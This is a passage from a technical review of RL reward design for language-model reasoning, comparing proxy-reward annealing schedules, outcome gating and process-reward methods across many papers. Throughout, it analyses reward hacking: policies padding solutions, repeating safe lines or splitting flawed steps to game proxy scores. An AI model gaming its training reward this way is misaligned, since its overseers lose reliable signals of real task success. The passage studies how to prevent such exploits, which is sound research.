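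Liu and colleagues tested the general method in the five settings that Laidlaw and colleagues had used. It achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. In RLHF, it also had a better worst-case result than an ensemble of reward models, and the ensemble only slightly improved on the base policy's true reward.

The new method maximises worst-case reward, so part of any advantage on that measure follows from its objective. The researchers also had no principled way to choose *r*. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen *r* ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

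The method is weakest in states the base policy never visits, because nothing limits how bad the true reward there could be. The researchers excluded attempts that reached such states from the worst-case figures. The version with known features also did worse when the researchers evaluated it with features missing from its training. For a proof, such a feature might be whether the model has proved the lemmas it uses. If none of the proxies measures that, varying their weights cannot stop the policy from neglecting it.

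### The missing test of all three signals

None of these experiments trains a policy on coherence, information gain and goal distance together. Reward-model ensembles combine several estimates of the same thing, and IGPO combines information gain with an outcome reward. The robust method comes closer because its pandemic environment has separate terms for infections, the severity of restrictions and the smoothness of changes. However, these terms do not correspond to the three signals.

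*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) combined answer length, a penalty for repetition and relevance to the question into a reward for language models, and varied that reward by type of question. The paper aimed to imitate a gold reward model using features people could understand, so it tested whether its reward and the gold model's score rose together during training. A good match would show that the features captured what the gold model rewarded, including any errors in its scores.

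Researchers could test this directly by training policies on each of the three signals alone, on each pair and on all three, with the same outcome reward throughout. They would then need to check the reasoning in the trained policies' attempts, since a correct final answer can follow from an unproved lemma. Comparing the proxies' errors on those attempts with their errors before training would show how much optimisation had raised ρ. A low correlation before training would not rule out shared errors, because flawed attempts that all three signals reward may at first be too rare to appear in the sample.

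## Shifting weight from proxies to the final answer during training

If combined proxies share a fault, it remains throughout training. An annealing schedule is meant to shift weight to the outcome reward once the policy succeeds often enough to learn from it. The outcome reward then discourages habits that earned proxy reward without leading to correct answers. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) follow this approach in *ExpRL*, where they train a model on a judge's scores before switching to a reward based on the final answer. They write that the scores need not be perfectly accurate, because the first stage only has to encourage broad and diverse behaviour.

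The outcome reward can correct the proxies' errors only if the policy still produces some correct answers when the weight shifts. A calculation shows why the policy may no longer produce any.

### When an exploit pays better than honest work

Suppose each attempt earns

(1 − w) · correct + w · proxy

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the proxy score lies between 0 and 1. An honest policy solves 30% of the problems, and its attempts have an average proxy score of 0.5. An exploiting policy never solves a problem but always gets a proxy score of 1, for example by restating one safe line ten times for a coherence reward.

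The honest policy earns an average reward of 0.3(1 − w) + 0.5w, or 0.3 + 0.2w, and the exploiting policy earns w. The two rewards are equal when w is 0.375, and the exploiting policy earns more above that weight. For example, the exploiting policy earns 0.50 and the honest policy 0.40 when w is 0.5, but lowering w to 0.2 changes these rewards to 0.20 and 0.34.

If honest attempts succeed with probability *p* and the proxy scores stay the same, the exploit has a higher expected reward whenever w exceeds *p*/(*p* + 0.5).

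| Success rate of honest attempts | Weight above which the exploit pays more |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.375 |
| 60% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

An annealing schedule therefore gives the proxy its highest weight early in training, when the exploit has the greatest advantage. For honest work to earn more reward than the exploit throughout training, a designer would have to start the proxy weight w near zero and raise it as the policy improved, but then the proxy would not help the policy reach its first successes.

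Annealing can still work because training reinforces behaviour that the policy already samples, rather than moving immediately to the behaviour with the highest reward. If partial progress is common in the first attempts and the exploit is rare, the policy may learn to solve problems before it finds the exploit. The schedule depends on this order, which is not guaranteed.

### Forms of schedule

The simplest schedule is a step switch, which trains on the proxy at first and then sets the proxy weight w to zero. Linear decay lowers w by the same amount at every update. Delayed decay keeps w almost constant for most of training and then lowers it quickly. The table compares these schedules with a constant weight in a run of K = 1,000 updates that starts with w at 0.5. The last column gives the share of training during which w is above 0.375.

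| Schedule | Weight after *k* updates | Above 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 100% |
| Step switch | 0.5 for the first 300 updates, then 0 | 30% |
| Linear decay | 0.5 · (1 − *k*/K) | 25% |
| Delayed decay | 0.5 / (1 + e^((*k* − 0.9K)/10)) | 89% |

Delayed decay gives the policy more than three times as long as linear decay to find and learn the exploit. But it also keeps the proxy's guidance for longer, which helps if the policy still needs it.

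A designer can also lower w when the policy reaches a measured level of performance, such as solving 10% of a set of held-out problems. This avoids guessing how many updates the first stage needs. But if the policy finds the exploit first, it never reaches 10% and w stays high, so this trigger also needs a time limit. Waiting for the proxy reward to level off is no safer, because it also levels off once the policy has fully learned the exploit. Other methods, including the constraint multipliers described earlier, learn the weights during training.

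### Why lowering the weight later may not help

Suppose the policy in the example settles on the exploit while w is 0.5. Every answer in a GRPO group is then wrong, so the outcome term is zero for all of them. If the designer now lowers w to zero, every attempt gets zero reward, so every advantage is also zero. The policy keeps producing the exploit because no update moves it away.

A policy that still makes some honest attempts can recover, but this may take too long to be practical. If one attempt in 100 is honest, 0.3% of attempts are correct and about 5% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. If one attempt in 100,000 is honest, only about one group in 21,000 contains a correct answer.

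GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a further obstacle when w is small but not zero. Suppose w has fallen to 0.1, well below the threshold, and a group contains one honest attempt and 15 exploits that earn 0.10 each. The honest attempt has a 30% chance of being correct, which would earn it 0.95 and an advantage of +3.87. Otherwise it earns 0.05 and an advantage of −3.87. The two advantages are equal in size because the division scales the 0.05 gap and the 0.85 gap to the same magnitude.

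The honest attempt's expected advantage is therefore −1.55, so training makes honest attempts even rarer. This holds for every weight between 0 and two thirds, as long as honest attempts succeed less than half the time and are too rare to share a group. If the designer removes the division, the expected advantage rises to about +0.21 at the same weight, and the policy can move back toward honest work.

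With ordinary GRPO, training moves an honest policy toward the exploit when the proxy weight w is above roughly 0.375, but lowering w below that level does not move an exploiting policy back. The policy keeps exploiting as long as w stays above zero, however small it gets. Setting w to exactly zero removes the penalty on honest failures, but the policy can then recover only after it samples a correct answer, which is rare.

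### When to lower the weight

The proxy's weight has to fall before the policy learns mainly to exploit the proxy, but lowering it too soon can leave the policy with no reward. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated UR5 robot arm to reach randomly placed goals, with a reward for arriving and, in some runs, a potential-based reward for getting closer. The arm's performance score was 64.23 with the distance reward throughout and 0.00 with only the reward for arriving. It was also 0.00 when the researchers removed the distance reward after one, two or three twelfths of training. The arm had apparently not learned to reach the goal often enough for the remaining reward to help. These runs don't test removal in the second half of training.

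With GRPO, the outcome reward can become useful while the policy still fails most attempts. If every problem is equally hard, half of all groups of 16 attempts contain at least one correct answer once the success rate reaches 4.2%. With groups of four, the rate has to reach 16%. A designer who samples more attempts per problem can therefore start lowering the proxy's weight earlier.

The share of groups that contain both correct and wrong answers is a better guide than the average success rate. A policy that always solves 10% of the problems and never solves the others has a success rate of 10%, but none of its groups has mixed outcomes. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a paper on training a model to persuade in conversations, reports that only 10.3% of its groups of four lacked mixed outcomes when the process reward had a weight of 0.5. The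 process reward still gave 83% of those groups a nonzero advantage.

The total reward is a poor guide to when to lower w, because changing w changes what the reward measures. In the example, the exploiting policy's reward falls from 0.5 to 0 as w falls to zero, but by then the policy has already stopped answering correctly. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* also warns against choosing the weight by training reward. With a process weight of 1, the score on held-out scenarios was 16.6 points below the training score. At weights of 0 and 0.5, the held-out score was higher, probably because the test allowed ten turns per conversation and training only six. A designer should therefore track correctness on held-out problems from the start, and save earlier versions of the policy in case the weight is lowered too late.

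### The best constant weight as a control

Researchers often compare a schedule with training on the outcome reward alone. A gain over that baseline may come entirely from the proxy, in which case a constant proxy weight would have worked just as well. A better control is training with the best constant proxy weight.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) provides such a control for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on a weighted sum of an outcome reward and a process reward. The process reward was the share of calculation steps that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test questions, but checked the reasoning on only 45 and did not report those checks for two of the weights.

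| Process weight | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 steps |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 1 (process only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

A schedule in this set-up would have to beat the 63.7% reached with a constant proxy weight, not just the 53.8% reached with the outcome reward alone. A schedule that reached 60% would improve on the outcome reward alone but still do worse than never lowering the proxy's weight.

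The process reward was unusually close to the true objective. It compared numbers with those in a correct solution, where the last calculation normally gives the final answer, so process-only training still rewarded correct answers. The result is therefore not evidence that a designer can safely keep a coherence reward or a learned judge at full weight.

Process-only training was accurate, but it produced the least valid reasoning and the largest deviation in length. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the reasoning as improved. The model wrote long solutions that sometimes duplicated steps. On the 45-question sample, 64% of its steps matched the reference, compared with 77% after outcome-only training, which is odd because process-only training rewarded such matches. Training with a weight of 0.9 was 2.6 points less accurate than process-only training but did much better on both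 measures of reasoning. A schedule could be worthwhile if it combined the accuracy of process-only training with reasoning of that quality, but Palandye and colleagues did not test one.

The best constant weight also differs between tasks and models. *SCRIBE* (2026) tried process-reward weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 when training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason and use tools. A weight of 0.3 was best on all three tests and 0.7 was worst. On MATH500, accuracy was 95.8% at 0.3 and 82.7% at 0.7. In *OASES* (2026), which trains search agents, the best weight on one set of questions was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. A stronger model may need less help from the process reward, though two models are too few to establish this. A schedule may therefore beat one arbitrary constant weight only because that weight was too high or too low.

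### Judge scores first, then final answers

Xiang and colleagues tested an abrupt switch to an outcome-only reward on hard mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 64 attempts at each problem, so an outcome reward had little to reinforce. For the first 230 training steps, a copy of the same model graded each attempt's progress from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference solution that the policy could not see. The next 500 steps used only the outcome reward.

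In one version, the judge graded whole attempts, and in the other it graded the text up to the end of each section. In the second version, each section after the first received the change in grade since the previous section, and the first received its grade minus the final grade. These values sum to zero over an attempt, so a policy cannot raise the total by writing more sections.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four competition tests after both stages. The first stage differs from row to row, and the second stage is the same for all rows.

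| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference solutions | 26.6 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
| Outcome reward | 56.0 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| Self-distillation | 55.6 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 35.2 |
| Judge, whole attempts | 59.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| Judge, sections | 58.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

Self-distillation trained the model to match the predictions it made when it could see the reference solution. Both versions with a judge did better on average than every alternative. Averaged across the four tests, grading whole attempts scored 2.4 points higher than the outcome reward before the second stage and 3.7 points higher after it. Policies trained on section grades also began to solve previously unsolved training problems fastest. Both results fit the idea that a dense reward gives the outcome reward more correct answers to reinforce.

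The experiment is stronger evidence for starting with dense rewards than for dropping them later. No run kept the judge for all 730 steps, and none mixed the two rewards at a constant weight. If the judge had stayed throughout, the policy might have done just as well, or it might have learned to exploit the judge.

Xiang and colleagues gave zero reward to any attempt that exceeded the length limit, because the policy could otherwise raise its reward with overly long answers. With section grades, answers still grew longer during the first stage until they reached the limit. The judge also made errors. On mathematics, its false-positive and false-negative rates averaged 17.8% with the right reference solution and 39.2% with none. These rates come from a fixed set of attempts, so they don't show whether errors became more common as the policy trained against the judge.

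Dense rewards did not help as much on programming tasks. In a separate experiment with only the first stage, an eight-billion-parameter model solved 36.5% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 41.9% after training with the judge and 55.0% after training with an outcome reward. The model already succeeded often enough to learn from running its code, so it needed much less help getting its first successes.

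### A switch compared with a fixed mix

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared a switch directly with a constant weight. For each problem, they collected correct solutions from several language models and identified intermediate conclusions, usually formulas or numerical results, that the solutions shared. The proxy, called node coverage, is the fraction of these conclusions that a program finds in the policy's solution by matching text.

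The researchers combined coverage with the outcome reward in three ways. A fixed mix gave each a weight of 0.5. A second rule used whichever was larger as the reward, so coverage mattered only when the answer was wrong. The third method, a switch, used only coverage for the first pass through the training data and only the outcome reward after that. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 for Qwen3 models of two sizes and two learning algorithms.

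| Model and algorithm | Outcome only | Fixed mix | Larger of the two | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 54.4 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| 4 billion, DAPO | 58.4 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| 8 billion, GRPO | 76.0 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| 8 billion, DAPO | 70.6 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 77.6 |

The switch scored highest in every row, though it beat the outcome reward by only 0.6 points in the third. It was less reliable on the easier GSM8K problems, where the smaller model trained with GRPO scored 92.1% with the outcome reward, 92.8% with the fixed mix and only 83.0% with the switch.

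Yan and colleagues expect a policy at the end of the first stage to cover many intermediate conclusions without being able to answer the question. If so, many of its groups of sampled responses might contain no correct answer, and the policy would learn nothing from them under GRPO. This drop did not occur when the same model was trained with DAPO, which filters out such groups. But the larger model improved on GSM8K under GRPO, from 79.1% to 88.7%, so the explanation is uncertain. The results also appear to come from single training runs.

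Solution lengths suggest that the fixed mix encouraged padding. The next table compares the smaller model's solutions to the easiest and hardest MATH-500 problems after training with DAPO.

| Reward | Easy: accuracy | Easy: tokens | Hard: accuracy | Hard: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.7% | 357 | 41.8% | 1,761 |
| Fixed mix | 76.7% | 2,219 | 46.3% | 5,755 |
| Larger of the two | 79.1% | 736 | 42.5% | 2,428 |
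| Switch | 83.7% | 502 | 49.3% | 2,659 |

On easy problems, the fixed mix made solutions six times as long without making them more accurate. On the full test set, it had the highest node coverage, 78.4%, but its accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 76.7% coverage and 87.2% accuracy for the switch. These figures are consistent with Yan and colleagues' warning that a policy might put off the final answer and write extra intermediate conclusions to collect reward. Yan and colleagues did not inspect the extra text to see whether it was useful reasoning.

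Using the larger of the two rewards reduced the extra length, since coverage adds nothing to the reward for a correct solution. But a wrong solution that mentions every expected conclusion gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct one. In the earlier example, this rule would give the exploiting policy a reward of 1 and the honest policy 0.65, assuming that the honest policy's wrong attempts have a proxy score of 0.5.

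### Delayed decay in a search agent

He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, compared several schedules for the same set of proxies. Their method, TIRESRAG-R1, trains a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The outcome reward is the F1 score of the model's answer. Three further rewards have their own fixed weights, all multiplied by a common factor that changes during training:

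- Thinking, with a weight of 0.6: a language model's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1.
- Sufficiency, with a weight of 0.3: 1 if a language model judges that the reasoning and the documents found support the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Reflection, with a weight of 0.3: +1 for changing a wrong answer to a correct one, and −1 for the reverse.

A wrong final answer could therefore earn up to 0.9 from the first two, almost as much as the outcome reward for a perfect answer. The researchers worried that the model could overfit to these signals and neglect accuracy, so they used delayed decay. The common factor is 1/(1 + e^((*t* − 0.9*T*)/10)), where *t* is the current step and *T* is the total number of steps. It stays close to 1 for most of training and falls to one half 90% of the way through.

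The 10 in this formula is a fixed number of steps, so the proxies' weight at the end of training depends on the length of the run. The factor ends near zero in a 1,000-step run but at 0.27 in a 100-step run, so the proxies still count at the end of the shorter run. The pseudocode in the paper also swaps *t* and *T*, which would keep the factor near zero throughout a long run.

He and colleagues compared this schedule with constant weights, linear decay and a schedule that lowers the weights early. Delayed decay was best or second best on all four sets of test questions. Constant weights gave fairly stable but lower scores. Early decay did slightly better on one set and worse on the others. Linear decay did worst, with 2.35 percentage points fewer exactly correct answers on average. The researchers conclude that linear decay removed the proxies too early.

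A gap of this size is weak evidence for one shape of schedule over another. Three of the test sets have 500 questions and the fourth has 125, so chance differences in the questions could explain much of it. Dropping questions on which all of the model's attempts were right or all were wrong mattered far more. Without this filter, training collapsed late in the run, and the average share of exactly correct answers fell from 39.3% to 16.4%.

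In the 0.375 example, the policy becomes trapped because the proxy keeps rewarding the exploit in groups with no correct answer. The filter removes that danger by dropping those groups, so TIRESRAG-R1 could keep its proxies at high weights for longer. But without those groups, the experiment does not test the usual reason for starting with proxies, which is to help the policy find its first success on a question. The proxies mainly distinguished between attempts on questions the model could already sometimes answer.

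### Adding rewards later

The opposite order has also worked in some tasks. Besides removing the distance reward early, Park and colleagues tried adding it after an initial period with only the reward for arriving. Their comparison was inspired by toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue specific goals. The robot arm scored 94.15 when they added the distance reward after a quarter of training, and 64.23 when it had this reward from the start. Adding the reward later also gave the best result in their maze tasks. In a lunar landing simulation, the result depended heavily on timing. The average score was 138.71, 63.40 and 168.88 for the three switching points, compared with 142.50 with only the reward for landing.

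Training without the distance reward at first may have given the arm more varied experience before the reward narrowed its behaviour. The distance reward was also potential-based, which in theory guarantees that adding it does not change which policy is best. Most proxies for reasoning lack this guarantee, but it meant that Park and colleagues did not need to remove the distance reward before the end of training to protect the final result.

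Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, add rewards later for a different reason. They first train robots on a task reward, including any shaping terms that help with the task, and then add terms for how the robot should move, such as smoothly and with little energy. A robot saves the most energy by standing still, so if the energy term counts from the start, the robot may learn to stand still before it discovers how to do the task.

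Their method starts the second stage when the task reward levels off, which it detects by fitting a line to recent rewards and checking that the slope is nearly zero. The reward must also be more than 1.5 times what a random policy earns, which prevents a switch before learning has begun. The researchers also tried fixed thresholds, but these needed adjusting for each task. After the switch, the behaviour terms can reach their final weight at once, linearly or along a cosine curve. The method stores the task and behaviour rewards separately, so the robot can reuse old experience with the new weights.

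On four object-handling tasks in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator, this method had an average success rate of 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when the behaviour terms counted from the start. The final weight was 0.25 in both cases. For a mobile robot, the rates were 65.8% and 52.4%. The averages come from three runs per setting.

These results don't conflict with dense-to-sparse schedules, because the added terms have a different purpose. A designer who rewards a policy for the number of subgoals it proves wants correct proofs, so that proxy should fade once the policy can write them. But a designer who rewards smooth movement still wants it after the robot has learned the task, so that term belongs in the final objective and its weight must not fall to zero. DeepSeek-AI followed a similar order when it used a human-preference model late in R1's training.

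Whether to reward a proxy early or late in training can depend on why the designer uses it. If a designer rewards coherence as a sign that a proof is probably correct, its weight should fall as correct proofs become common. If the designer wants people to be able to read the proof, it makes more sense to add the coherence reward once the policy can solve the problem.

### Faster learning and less hacking

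Most of these experiments measure how well a schedule helps the policy learn. Xiang et al. and He et al. report higher accuracy, which could come from finding more correct answers early on, from less exploitation of the proxies, or from both. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to track the proxy score and correctness separately and look for periods when the proxy score rises but correctness does not.

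The robot experiments come closest to this. Freitag and colleagues report both the task reward and the total reward. In some environments, runs that used every reward term from the start earned a higher total reward than the two-stage runs, mostly where the task reward was low and the robot exploited the behaviour terms without learning the task. The two-stage method matched or improved on the task reward in all but one environment. This is evidence that the order of rewards can reduce reward hacking, but the experiments tested adding behaviour terms late rather than fading out proxies.

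The best evidence for language models comes from *ConsensusBench*, which compares the fixed mix with the switch. The fixed mix led to longer solutions and higher coverage but lower accuracy than the switch. None of the language-model experiments described here uses a proxy with a known exploit and counts how often each schedule leads the policy to the exploit. Such a test would also need to continue training after w reaches zero, to measure how often an exploiting policy recovers.

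Even a well-timed schedule may leave some habits in place. Once only the final answer counts, the outcome reward discourages habits that lead to wrong answers but doesn't directly affect harmless padding. After the switch in Yan and colleagues' experiment, solutions were still 35% to 51% longer than those of the model trained on outcomes alone. Some of the extra length was probably useful, because accuracy was also higher, but the outcome reward would not have penalized any padding left from the first stage.

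## Tying proxies to the final answer without a schedule

An annealing schedule lowers a proxy's weight for every answer at once, so the designer has to get the timing right. The alternative is to keep the weight constant and make each answer's proxy reward depend on whether that answer is correct. This avoids the timing problem, but the simplest version doesn't help a policy that has not yet produced a correct answer.

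### Rewarding good reasoning only in correct answers

Outcome gating gives the process reward only if the final answer is correct. In the earlier example, the exploiting policy beat the honest one whenever the proxy's weight exceeded 0.375. With gating, the exploiting policy receives no reward at any weight because it never solves a problem, while the honest policy still receives a reward for each problem it solves.

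Suppose a policy writes four answers to one question, two correct and two wrong. A correct answer earns 1. A process reward model (PRM) also gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and adds twice that score to the reward. The table shows each answer's advantage under four rules. The last column uses centring, which is described below.

| Answer | PRM score | Outcome only | Plain sum | Gated sum | Centred scores |
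|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 0.8 | +1.00 | +1.39 | +1.47 | +2.60 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.28 | +0.37 | +1.40 |
| Wrong, fluent | 0.9 | −1.00 | +0.28 | −0.92 | −0.40 |
| Wrong, clumsy | 0.3 | −1.00 | −1.39 | −0.92 | −1.60 |

The plain sum makes the fluent wrong answer more likely and the unusual correct one less likely. Gating reverses both effects. It still favours the clearer of the two correct answers but treats both wrong answers alike.

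Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply gating to programming. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls their method Posterior-GRPO. The policy writes out its reasoning and then a program. If the program passes every test, the reward is 1 plus a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning. To train the scorer, the researchers had a language model write improved versions of a piece of reasoning and versions with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The scorer learned to prefer the better version, but the larger of two scorers chose correctly on only 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs.

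Gating still helped. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on programming benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO without the reasoning score, and 58.5% after GRPO with the gated score. In mathematics, gating raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three tests from 48.0% to 51.5%. The model's MATH-500 score did not change, and much of the gain came from two more correct answers on the 30-problem AIME.

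When the researchers removed the gate and added the reasoning score to the reward, the score rose to almost 1 within 50 steps while programming performance stagnated. The sum still gave a correct program at least as much reward as a wrong one, so performance probably stagnated because the reasoning score was easier to raise than the number of working programs. A soft gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed, did better than the plain sum but worse than the strict gate. These comparisons cover only the first 500 training steps on one benchmark.

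Even with the gate, a policy can raise its average reward by giving up correctness for a higher reasoning score. Fan and colleagues describe the gate as a hard constraint that prevents this, but that is true only of a single answer. A policy that solves 60% of problems with an average reasoning score of 0.2 earns 0.72 per attempt, while one that solves 40% with a score of 1 earns 0.80.

*PAPO* (2026) reduces this problem by normalising the outcome reward over the whole group and the process score over the correct answers only. The process advantages then average zero among correct answers, so higher reasoning scores cannot make up for fewer correct answers. But if a group has only two correct answers and their process scores differ, their process advantages are +1 and −1, however small the difference. If the outcome and process advantages have equal weight, the unusual correct answer in the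 table gets a total advantage of zero.

### When every answer is wrong

If all four answers are wrong, a strict gate gives each one a process reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Designers most need intermediate rewards in this case. *VeriGate* found that, before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH questions, and one pass of GRPO training reduced this only to 39.9%. On the harder DAPO set, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. The figures for a 7-billion-parameter model were only a few points lower.

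A gated process reward still provides a signal when every answer is correct, because the reasoning behind those answers can receive different scores. But that signal is least useful on problems the policy already solves every time.

*VeriGate* uses the opposite gate. If a group contains both correct and wrong answers, only the outcome reward counts. If all the answers are wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and each step's reward is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The method then normalises these sums within the group, as GRPO does with whole-answer rewards. *VeriGate* reports that average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one.

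The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if the PRM inflates these sums equally for every answer in a group. The proof does not cover an exploit that appears in only some of the answers. For instance, because the method adds up step scores, padding a solution with extra steps can still increase its reward.

This fallback also relies on the PRM where it is least accurate. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions to DAPO problems.

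Any method that lets the policy learn from groups of wrong answers can also reinforce an exploit in those groups, as in the earlier example of one honest attempt among 15 exploits. Strict gating avoids this only because it does not rank wrong answers.

### Ranking wrong answers against each other

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, let the PRM rank wrong answers without giving them a bonus on average. Their method, PROGRS, first calculates the usual outcome advantages. It then subtracts the wrong answers' average PRM score from each wrong answer's score, while correct answers keep their full scores. It multiplies the results by a weight and adds them to the outcome advantages.

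In the table, the two wrong answers have an average score of 0.6, so centring changes their scores to +0.3 and −0.3. The method doubles these and adds them to the outcome advantage of −1. The policy still learns to avoid the fluent wrong answer, but less strongly than the clumsy one. If all four answers were wrong, their outcome advantages would be zero and the centred scores alone would rank them.

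In one of the researchers' examples, the policy had to find the maximum of an expression in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument was well organised, and the PRM scored it 0.736. Centring subtracted 0.643, the average score of the wrong answers in its group, which reduced its bonus to 0.093.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight attempts per question and tested it on MATH-500.

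| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.4% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% |
| Without centring | 67.8% |
| Without the coherence penalty | 71.8% |

The coherence penalty lowers an answer's score when its step scores fluctuate within a window of three steps. It added about three points here, but without centring, the process reward did no better than the outcome reward alone. Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. PROGRS scored higher than the better outcome-only run on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower than the same run on the 40-question AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%).

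PROGRS subtracts a constant only from wrong answers' scores, which makes wrong answers less likely on average and probably explains much of the benefit. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that this centring reduces noise without changing the expected update. That would be true if they subtracted the constant from every answer's score. In a comparison with four attempts per question, PROGRS scored 74.1% on MATH-500, while subtracting one average from all answers scored 63.8%. The paper says that PROGRS was best on all six tests in this comparison, but its figures show the single average slightly ahead on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

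### Putting process and outcome on one scale

PROGRS gives a whole answer one advantage. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, instead give each part of an answer its own advantage:

1. The method splits the answer at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token.
2. A PRM gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. The method subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.289, the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution over that range.
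3. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with a penalty for excessive length. The method subtracts the group's average from this outcome reward and adds the result to every segment's score.

In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the average outcome reward is zero if none of them is too long. A segment that scores 0.9 has an advantage of +2.38 in a correct answer and +0.38 in a wrong one, so training can reinforce good steps in a failed solution. If every answer is wrong, the outcome part of the advantage is zero and the same segment gets +1.38. Training then depends only on the PRM's scores, and unlike with centring, every wrong answer in the group can become more likely at once.

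When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on process advantages from the PRM, its answers became shorter and eventually turned into meaningless strings.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4% on MATH-500 when trained with PRPO, which uses both signals, and 61.2% with GRPO. With PURE, which judges a solution by its worst step, it scored 64.2%, one question out of 500 fewer than with PRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% with PRPO, 71.4% with PURE and 69.8% with GRPO.

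The method also depends heavily on where it divides the answer. With segments of equal length, accuracy on MATH fell to 29.8%, and with random division it fell to 2.4%. Ding and colleagues suggest that these segments mixed correct and incorrect reasoning. With the average and spread of the current answers' scores in place of the fixed 0.5 and 0.289, accuracy reached 64.0% but dropped suddenly to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the training data.

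### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench test whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution, not whether its scores are suitable as rewards. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the PRM only to locate that error. Its method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first mistake. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns 0.5 for the steps before its first mistake, however many there are. VPPO gives this value to each token before the mistake and zero to each token after it, then subtracts the group's average.

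Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, but the first third of each is sound. The average value is about 0.17, so the advantage is +0.33 before the mistake and −0.17 after it. VPPO can therefore train the policy to keep a good beginning and try a different continuation, even if no attempt succeeds.

Liu and colleagues found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first error. On eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 initial attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. However, the model made 32 attempts from each correct beginning, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of these successes may be due only to the extra attempts.

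The policy learned to game this reward too, by splitting a large flawed step into many smaller ones so that more of its text came before the first mistake. The total reward for a wrong answer stayed at 0.5, but more tokens received a positive signal. The researchers reduced this gaming by giving no reward to the last stretch of the correct part, equal in length to the question. They acknowledge that the method still depends on how the policy numbers its steps.

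The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The weighted sum combines the outcome reward with the average PRM score.

| Policy | Outcome only | Weighted sum | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The PRM made training worse in the weighted sum and better in VPPO, so its effect depended on how the designer used its scores. The VPPO gains are modest, between 1.4 and 1.9 points, but appear with all three policies. Finding the first error added only about 10% to the time for each training step.

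These gains are hard to compare across papers because the outcome-only baselines differ. Ding and colleagues and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight attempts per question and tested it on MATH-500. Their outcome-only baselines scored 61.2% and 68.4%, respectively, and that 7.2-point gap is larger than the gain from either method. PRPO, the method from Ding and colleagues, scored 64.4%, which is below the other paper's baseline.

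### Comparisons with annealing

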